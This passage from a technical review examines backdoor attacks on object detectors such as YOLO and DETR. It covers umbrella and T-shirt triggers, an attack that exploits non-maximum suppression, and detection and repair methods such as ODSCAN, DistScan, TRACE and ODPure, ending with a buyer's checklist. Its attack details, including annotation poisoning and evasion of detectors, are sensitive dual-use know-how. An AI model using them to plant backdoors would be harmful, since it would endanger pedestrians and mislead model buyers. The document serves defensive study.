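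The attacker changes only annotations, either relabelling people with umbrellas as stop signs or deleting their boxes. The changes affected 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images. In six videos with varied light, angle and distance, the attacks succeeded in about 99% of frames on average on both YOLOv3 and YOLOv8. They also worked in a video where the distance ranged up to 17 metres. In three more videos, where the person and umbrella kept changing position, average success rates were 95% to 98%.

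A bystander would see nothing odd about a trigger such as an umbrella in the rain. Someone auditing the training data has a better chance of noticing the attack, because a person labelled "stop sign" is an obvious mistake. A missing box looks more like an ordinary annotation error, until the auditor notices that the people without boxes are all under umbrellas.

The experiments did not include a DETR-style detector, but one might learn this kind of trigger well. In YOLOv3, the 40 × 40 output grid responded to the arrangement but the finer 80 × 80 grid did not, probably because each of its cells draws on too little of the image to cover both objects. DETR's encoder connects all cells, so it should relate a person to an umbrella more easily.

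### Phantom needs a step that DETR lacks

*Phantom*, published at the CVPR conference in 2026, activates its backdoor when one object overlaps another, for example when a person stands in front of a sheep. The attack exploits non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the most confident of several overlapping boxes.

To turn the sheep into a dog, the attacker trains the detector to produce an extra "dog" box slightly to one side of the sheep. Suppose the sheep's box has a confidence of 0.8 and the dog's 0.6. When the sheep is alone, the suppression step keeps its box and removes the dog's. When a person with a confidence of 0.95 steps in front, the person's box suppresses the sheep's, but the dog's box survives because it overlaps the person's less. The attack works only if the suppression step compares boxes of different classes, which not every detector does. The attacker must also control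 training, because the attack needs an added loss term to keep the three confidences in the right order.

In *Phantom*'s supplementary tests on YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv11 and YOLOv12, the attacks succeeded 78.5% to 89.2% of the time on COCO and 90.7% to 98.0% on VOC. Clean mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell by at most 0.6 points. In an outdoor demonstration, when a person overlapped a car, the detector labeled the person "pizza".

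*Phantom* reports in its supplement that the method is currently ineffective on models without non-maximum suppression, such as DETR. Another passage mentions success on an unnamed "transformer-based detector", but the accompanying tables contain only YOLO versions. That detector could be a transformer that keeps the suppression step. Either way, *Phantom* is not evidence of a risk to DETR or DINO, which output their boxes without that step.

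### When the backdoor fires by accident

The more ordinary a trigger is, the more often it will appear by chance. Of these studies of natural triggers, only *CIS-BA* measures accidental activation. The table gives its false trigger rates, measured on frames where the person and umbrella were not in the trigger arrangement.

| Detector and goal | Average over three videos (%) | Worst video (%) |
|---|---|---|
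| YOLOv3, person becomes stop sign | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| YOLOv3, person disappears | 0.47 | 1.40 |
| YOLOv8, person becomes stop sign | 3.92 | 10.99 |
| YOLOv8, person disappears | 1.62 | 4.47 |

At 60 frames per second, a rate of 1% would mean one false activation every 1.7 seconds on average. In the worst video, false activations occurred mainly when the arrangement was close to a valid one, so the rate in ordinary street scenes is probably lower.

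But this measure leaves out the most likely accident. If a stranger happens to hold an umbrella in the right position, that is a valid trigger, and the backdoor activates as designed. About 1.5% of COCO's training images contain this arrangement. If it is equally common in the 5,000 validation images, about 75 of the supposedly clean test images contain the trigger. mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 still fell by at most 0.9 points, because the people in this arrangement are a small share of one class out of 80. A buyer who checked the model's detections on those 75 images, not just its average score, would probably find the backdoor.

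*Detector Collapse* recommends a "rare natural object" as the trigger, which should reduce such accidents. An attacker who only changes annotations can't follow this advice, because they depend on pictures already in the dataset. *CIS-BA* found that its attack became reliable only when at least 0.9% of the training images contained the arrangement. The trigger therefore has to be fairly common in the training data, and it will probably be common in use too.

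The T-shirt is a better compromise, since the attacker adds their own photographs and can choose an unusual design. The detector would still miss anyone else who wears the shirt. Ma and colleagues suggest a company uniform as a trigger, which would make a driverless car miss the company's staff, who wouldn't know they were wearing a trigger.

DETOUR uses a more ordinary object, a mug, as its trigger, and its main experiments don't test whether other mugs activate the backdoor. If other mugs do, a detector in an office would malfunction every day. They wouldn't activate it if the detector relies on the edges of the pasted rectangle instead.

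Whether anyone notices an accident also depends on the attacker's goal. A pedestrian labelled "pizza" stands out in the detector's output, and a false pedestrian may make a car brake. If the detector misses a person, the output contains no sign of them, so people may blame bad light or an ordinary error.

*TransCAB* reports a more obvious unintended effect. In one variant, the wearer was hidden in unrelated photographs, whose annotations did not match the shrunken pictures. The detector then missed other people, and often bicycles, when the wearer was in view. Clean accuracy fell by only 1% to 2%, so an ordinary test would barely have shown the problem, but anyone watching the live output would have seen it.

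### Can PASTA's two kinds of stealth survive?

An attacker who edits image files can achieve visual stealth on a DETR-style detector, at least as measured by the size of the pixel changes. Attention stealth is unproven on these detectors, and a faint trigger does not guarantee it, since AnywhereDoor's nearly invisible patterns visibly shifted a detector's heat map.

Visual stealth in PASTA's sense is practically impossible in front of an ordinary camera. An attacker can use an inconspicuous object instead, but this protects them only until someone connects the object with the detector's mistakes.

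Attention stealth could still be possible with a visible trigger, but it needs a different definition. Even a detector without a backdoor would fail PASTA's measure, because it should respond differently when someone puts a mug on an empty table. An inspector would want to know whether the response is normal for a picture that contains a mug, so it is better to compare a backdoored detector with a clean one on the same picture.

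The published heat maps give mixed evidence. In *CIS-BA*, YOLOv8's heat maps showed no suspicious concentration on the person or the umbrella. *Phantom* compared a clean detector with four backdoored ones on a picture of a person in front of a sheep. The map for the disappearance attack looked much like the clean one, but for the other three attacks the highlighted area grew and shifted towards the extra boxes. All of these are Grad-CAM maps for a few example pictures, and none shows the attention of a DETR-style detector. They suggest *PASTA* is right that a visible trigger conflicts with visual stealth, but too quick to assume that it also rules out stealth in attention.

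## How can a backdoored DETR-style detector be found and repaired?

A user can inspect a detector before deploying it, screen the images it receives, or retrain it to try to weaken a backdoor. Researchers have tested most of these defences on convolutional detectors or image classifiers. The published evidence for DETR-style detectors is limited to one screening method with detailed results on DETR, a few fine-tuning tests on DINO, and a model-inspection score averaged over DETR and other detectors.

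### Searching for the trigger

A defender can inspect a trained model by searching for a trigger. They add a small patch to some clean images and adjust the patch's pixels until the model misbehaves on most of the images. If a very small patch can do this, it probably resembles a trigger that an attacker planted.

Looking for a backdoor trigger in a classifier with 20 labels takes about 20 searches, one for each label the attacker might have chosen. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) explain in *ODSCAN* that a detector presents many more possibilities to check. The search must cover which object the trigger affects, where the trigger has to be, and whether the object changes class, moves or vanishes. Trying every change from one COCO class to another, at one minute each, would take more than four days, not counting searches for missing and false objects.

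The detector's output also gives the search less guidance. SSD, a convolutional detector, proposes 8,732 boxes per image, but only about eight remain after filtering on an average COCO image. A change to the patch can shift the scores of thousands of boxes without altering those eight, so the output doesn't show whether the change helped.

ODSCAN therefore works on the boxes before filtering. At that stage, a box that seems to move is actually one box changing from object to background and another changing from background to object, so the search only has to handle changes of class. A first pass selects the pairs of classes that look most suspicious. The main search then tries patches only near objects, because in most detectors a distant trigger has no consistent effect. The defender needs the model's weights and about 20 clean images per class. Django (2023), from an overlapping group of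 researchers, also tries to reconstruct triggers.

TrojAI, a competition run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, has included two rounds on object detectors. In round 13, ODSCAN came first with an AUROC of 0.926. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The runner-up scored 0.763, and the best method based on weight patterns scored 0.694. ODSCAN took about seven minutes per model. It also came second in round 10, with 0.951.

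ODSCAN did far worse in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, which tested attacks that affect a whole scene. It judged all 216 backdoored detectors clean. Some of these attacks had no particular victim class and others no particular target class, so there was no victim-target pair to find. The researchers also say that ODSCAN searches only for single-colour patches, which excludes a chessboard, although its own threat model allows any pattern.

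DETOUR's mug trigger would probably cause both problems on DETR, because four of DETOUR's six attack goals affect objects all over the image and a mug is not a patch of one colour. The assumption that triggers act only at close range may matter less, because ODSCAN searches next to objects, and a trigger that works anywhere also works there.

### Counting classes on clean images

The same paper, from August 2026, proposes DistScan, which looks for skewed class frequencies in the detector's predictions instead of searching for the trigger. It runs the detector on clean images, collects the predictions before non-maximum suppression deletes the overlapping ones, and counts how often each class appears. A clean detector should predict classes about as often as they occur in its training data. If an attacker relabelled thousands of cars and dogs as persons, the detector may predict "person" too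 often even without a trigger.

DistScan measures this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ p · log(p/m) + ½ Σ r · log(r/m), where m = (p + r)/2

Here p is a class's share of the predictions, r is its share of the training data, and the sums run over all classes. Suppose the training data is 50% persons, 30% cars and 20% dogs. If a detector's predictions are 49% persons, 31% cars and 20% dogs, the divergence is about 0.00007. If the shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.022, some 300 times as high.

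On YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, DistScan flagged 204 of the 216 backdoored models and raised one false alarm. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the same models. They also kept only very strong backdoors, which cut mAP on triggered images below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

DETR has no non-maximum suppression, so the nearest equivalent to these early predictions is the full set of class scores from its 100 object queries. A query that gives "no object" a probability of 95% still divides the other 5% among the real classes, and that division may reflect how common each class was in training. The signal could be weaker than in YOLO because DETR's queries exchange information to avoid duplicates, which may remove much of the repetition that DistScan counts before the model outputs any scores.

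The researchers did test DistScan on DETR, in a second set of 360 models that also included YOLOv8 and covered three of BadDet's attacks. DistScan's mean AUROC on this set was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. These averages include convolutional detectors, so they don't show how well either method works on DETR alone.

DistScan is also sensitive to its settings. On Faster R-CNN, using whole photographs instead of cropped single objects cut DistScan's accuracy on VOC from 96% to 68%. Raising the minimum confidence for counting a prediction from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut accuracy on COCO from 95% to 68%. Anyone using it on DINO or RF-DETR would first have to find suitable settings on models they trusted. They would also need reliable class counts for the training data. COCO's counts are public, but the buyer of a model trained on a private dataset would have to rely on the supplier's counts.

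### Two tests on one street scene

TRACE (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*) screens images while the detector is in use, and needs neither the model's weights nor its training data. It uses two tests, one suited to false objects and one to missing objects.

Suppose a trigger on the road in the earlier street scene makes the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there. TRACE faintly blends 30 unrelated backgrounds into the picture, one at a time, and records the confidence of every box. Detectors rely partly on context, so the real pedestrian's confidence might vary between 0.6 and 0.9. The false pedestrian's confidence depends only on the trigger, so it might stay at 0.98. TRACE treats unusually steady confidence as a warning sign.

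A stop sign could cause a false alarm, because stop signs all look alike and detectors recognise such objects confidently against almost any background. TRACE therefore compares each object with a reference picture of its class and ignores those that match well.

If the trigger makes the real pedestrian vanish instead, there is no box to measure, so TRACE pastes a small stop sign into the picture at many positions. On a clean image, the detector finds the sign wherever it is. Near a disappearance trigger, the detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply because the backdoor suppresses nearby objects too. When the sign covers the trigger completely, this confidence recovers, and the missing pedestrian may reappear. TRACE therefore treats large swings in this confidence as evidence of a possible trigger.

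TRACE combines the two measurements into one score per image. The table gives AUROC for DETR on COCO. Detector Cleanse, an older method from *BadDet*, blends pieces of clean objects into each box and checks how uncertain the prediction becomes.

| Attack on DETR | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.825 | 0.541 |
| Disappearance of one class | 0.857 | 0.679 |
| Regional misclassification | 0.777 | 0.629 |
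| Global misclassification | 0.846 | 0.588 |
| Disappearance of any object | 0.790 | 0.655 |
| Two ordinary objects together as the trigger | 0.756 | 0.632 |
| Mean, including *Detector Collapse* | 0.824 | 0.635 |

TRACE did better on YOLOv5 than on DETR (0.895 against 0.818 on VOC). Its lowest score in the table is for triggers made of two ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* explains in its supplementary material that these objects are also harmless features of the scene, so images containing the trigger are hard to tell from clean ones.

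With these scores, TRACE would still raise many false alarms in practice. Suppose it flags 80% of triggered images and 20% of clean ones, which is roughly consistent with its results on DETR. If one image in 10,000 contains a trigger, TRACE would raise about 2,000 false alarms for every triggered image. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers.

TRACE is also slow for live video, because its two tests need about 80 extra runs of the detector per image, or about 2,400 per second at 30 frames per second. It is better suited to uploaded pictures or a sample of frames.

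TRACE is only partly resistant to attackers who know how it works, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as resistant. When they trained a generation backdoor to avoid detection, TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.62, not far above chance. The attack became less reliable but still worked 73% of the time, so it could still cause harm.

### Cleaning the image

ODPure, the September 2026 method from Zeng and colleagues, tries to remove the trigger's effect so the detector can keep working. It makes 45 damaged copies of each image by applying 15 kinds of corruption (such as blur, noise and artificial snow) at three strengths. A generative image model then repairs the copies, and the detector processes all of them. ODPure keeps a box only if at least ten predictions of the same class agree closely on its position.

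The idea is that a real car remains recognisable in most copies, while a trigger survives only some kinds of damage. A false pedestrian should then appear in too few copies to be kept, and a hidden pedestrian should reappear in enough of them. The table shows the percentage attack success rates for YOLOv5 on COCO.

| Attack | Chessboard, before and after ODPure | Poké Ball sticker, before and after | Plain white patch, before and after |
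|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 94.6 → 1.5 | 95.4 → 31.1 | 95.0 → 62.3 |
| Disappearance | 99.9 → 25.4 | 99.5 → 26.2 | 96.1 → 56.4 |
| Generation | 99.8 → 0.0 | 99.8 → 29.2 | 88.2 → 57.0 |

ODPure worked well against the chessboard trigger, but a plain white patch kept at least half of its success rate in all three attacks. A white patch has no fine detail for the damage to destroy, and the repair step may treat it as part of the scene. Zeng and colleagues write that their method cuts the success of plain-coloured triggers by more than 60%, but none of their results for the white patch shows a cut that large.

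The ODPure experiments used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, not a DETR-style detector. ODPure needs only the detector's output, so a user could apply it to DETR without changing the model. It takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, so it is better suited to checking stored images than to driving a car.

Simpler cleaning has mixed results. A light blur removed most of the effect of PASTA's faint patch on one set of images, but compression is not a good defence against a strong visible square. Dunnett and colleagues found no level of JPEG compression that greatly weakened BadDet+ on DINO or FCOS without substantially lowering clean accuracy.

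### Retraining rarely removes the backdoor

Users often fine-tune a downloaded detector on their own images, but this may not remove a backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues tested fine-tuning on traffic signs with 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% and 4% of the training set, and repeated each test ten times with different images. In most cases, across all four detector types, including DINO, the BadDet+ trigger still made the detector miss more than 40% of the signs marked with it. Fine-tuning with a method that seeks weights whose loss stays low under small changes did not solve the problem either.

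This is to be expected, because the backdoored model already does well on clean images, so training on them should change it little. None of these images shows a triggered sign with its correct annotation, so the loss never directly penalises the backdoor. A user who knew the trigger could add such images, but the trigger is hard to find.

The misclassification attacks also survived in most tests. The original BadDet generally withstood fine-tuning better than BadDet+, so an attack that works better before fine-tuning isn't necessarily harder to remove.

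In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues knew of only one repair method designed for backdoored detectors, module inconsistency analysis (2024). It compares the part of a two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, that proposes regions that may contain objects with the part that classifies those regions. If a backdoor affects only one part, the two should disagree. The method had mixed success at detecting backdoors in the DistScan tests. It correctly classified 89% of Faster R-CNN models trained on VOC as backdoored or clean when the attack hid all objects, but did no better than chance when the attack added many false objects.

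The original DETR has no separate part that proposes regions, so a defender has no proposals to compare with its final predictions. DINO is closer to a two-stage detector because its encoder scores the cells before the decoder runs. A defender could in principle compare those early scores with the decoder's final classes, but no one appears to have published a test of this idea.

### What would have to change in defences for classifiers

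Two defences for vision transformers rely on a classifier making one prediction per image. The first covers the most-attended area with a black square. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022), this cut attack success on one transformer, CaiT, from 83.9% to 31.0%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 85.3% to 74.2%. The defender has to know roughly how large the trigger is.

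In a detector, each box has its own explanation, so there is no single most important area. Covering the most important part of every box would hide parts of many real objects, and could cover a distant pedestrian completely. If the attack makes an object vanish, there is no box to explain. A version of this defence for DETR would have to cover different parts of the image in turn and check whether new objects appear, much as TRACE does with its stop sign. A trigger trained with PASTA's attention term might also evade it.

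The second defence, from *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, repeatedly removes random patches from the image and counts how often the predicted label changes. The model can still recognise a dog when a few patches are missing, but a backdoor stops working when the trigger's patch is removed. If each of 30 attempts removes 6 of the image's 64 patches, and the trigger fits within one patch, there is a 95% chance that at least one attempt removes the trigger. Frequent label changes therefore suggest a small trigger.

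For triggers blended into the whole image, the method shuffles the patches instead. This makes a dog hard to recognise, but the trigger often still works, so a label that rarely changes is suspicious. Fewer than 1,000 clean images are enough to set the thresholds for both tests.

On a vision transformer, the method caught 90% to 96% of images with a small patch trigger, depending on the dataset. It wrongly flagged about 1% of clean images on two datasets, but 35% on the third, which has 200 classes. It can also clean a training set. After the researchers removed the flagged images and trained again, attack success fell to about chance, and the transformers lost little or no accuracy.

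Removing patches is riskier in a detector. If the street scene is divided into an 8 × 8 grid of 80-pixel patches, the stop sign fits entirely inside one. A clean detector should stop detecting the sign when that patch is removed, so a change in the output is not suspicious by itself. The defender would have to match boxes across runs and ignore changes to objects that were covered. Shuffling is even less suitable because it cuts objects into pieces and moves them, leaving no correct boxes to compare.

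### Does a visible trigger make defence easier?

Whether a person notices a trigger depends on what they can inspect. Someone who checks the training images may notice the same coloured square in thousands of them, but someone who buys finished weights may not see the trigger until an attacker uses it. A faint trigger is harder to notice in either case.

How well automated tools work depends more on the kind of trigger than on its visibility. ODPure removed almost all the misclassification caused by a chessboard trigger but was less effective against a plain white patch, although both are easy to see. On DETR, TRACE was least reliable when the trigger was two ordinary objects in plain sight. DistScan examines only clean images, so the trigger's appearance doesn't matter as long as the backdoor has changed the balance of classes.

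ODSCAN searches for small patches, so it is more likely to find visible triggers than faint patterns that cover the whole image. Such a pattern would also be a problem for TRACE's second test, because a pasted stop sign can't cover it. An artificial visible patch is therefore probably easier to defend against than a faint pattern, but both people and tools may miss a natural object used as a trigger.

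A visible trigger can be easy to test once someone suspects it. The mug that Liu and colleagues chose for DETOUR, for example, should work almost anywhere in view. But it is hard to know which object to suspect. A trigger that is an ordinary object may also set off the backdoor by accident, which gives an attentive user a chance to find it.

### What a buyer can check now

No published test can show that a DETR-style detector is free of backdoors. A buyer can still make an attack harder to hide, starting with the cheapest checks:

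- **Get the weights from the original publisher**, and compare the file's checksum with the published one if there is one. This catches a copy that someone altered later, but not a backdoor that the publisher planted.
- **Measure accuracy for each class**, not just the overall mAP, and compare it with a trusted model of the same design. This can expose a backdoor that greatly lowers accuracy, but many don't.
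- **Run a second detector from an unrelated source** on footage from the place where the system will work, and look at the images where the two disagree. Missing objects deserve particular attention, because nothing in the first detector's output points to them. This finds a backdoor only if the trigger appears in the footage.
- **Try likely triggers.** The buyer can paste coloured squares, chessboards and common objects into clean pictures at several sizes and positions, both on objects and on the background. The same patches on the trusted model show which errors come simply from covering part of the picture. It is worth checking whether the correct label disappears as well as whether a wrong one appears.
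- **Inspect the model with a tool such as ODSCAN or DistScan** if the weights or raw class scores are available. A warning is a good reason to reject the model, but a clean result is weak evidence, especially on DETR.
- **Don't rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.** The buyer should repeat the trigger tests afterwards, since fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor without removing it.

If a missed object could injure someone, the buyer can go further and train the detector on data they have checked, starting from weights they have good reason to trust. Once the detector is in use, a second detector or another kind of sensor can check its output without relying on the same model.
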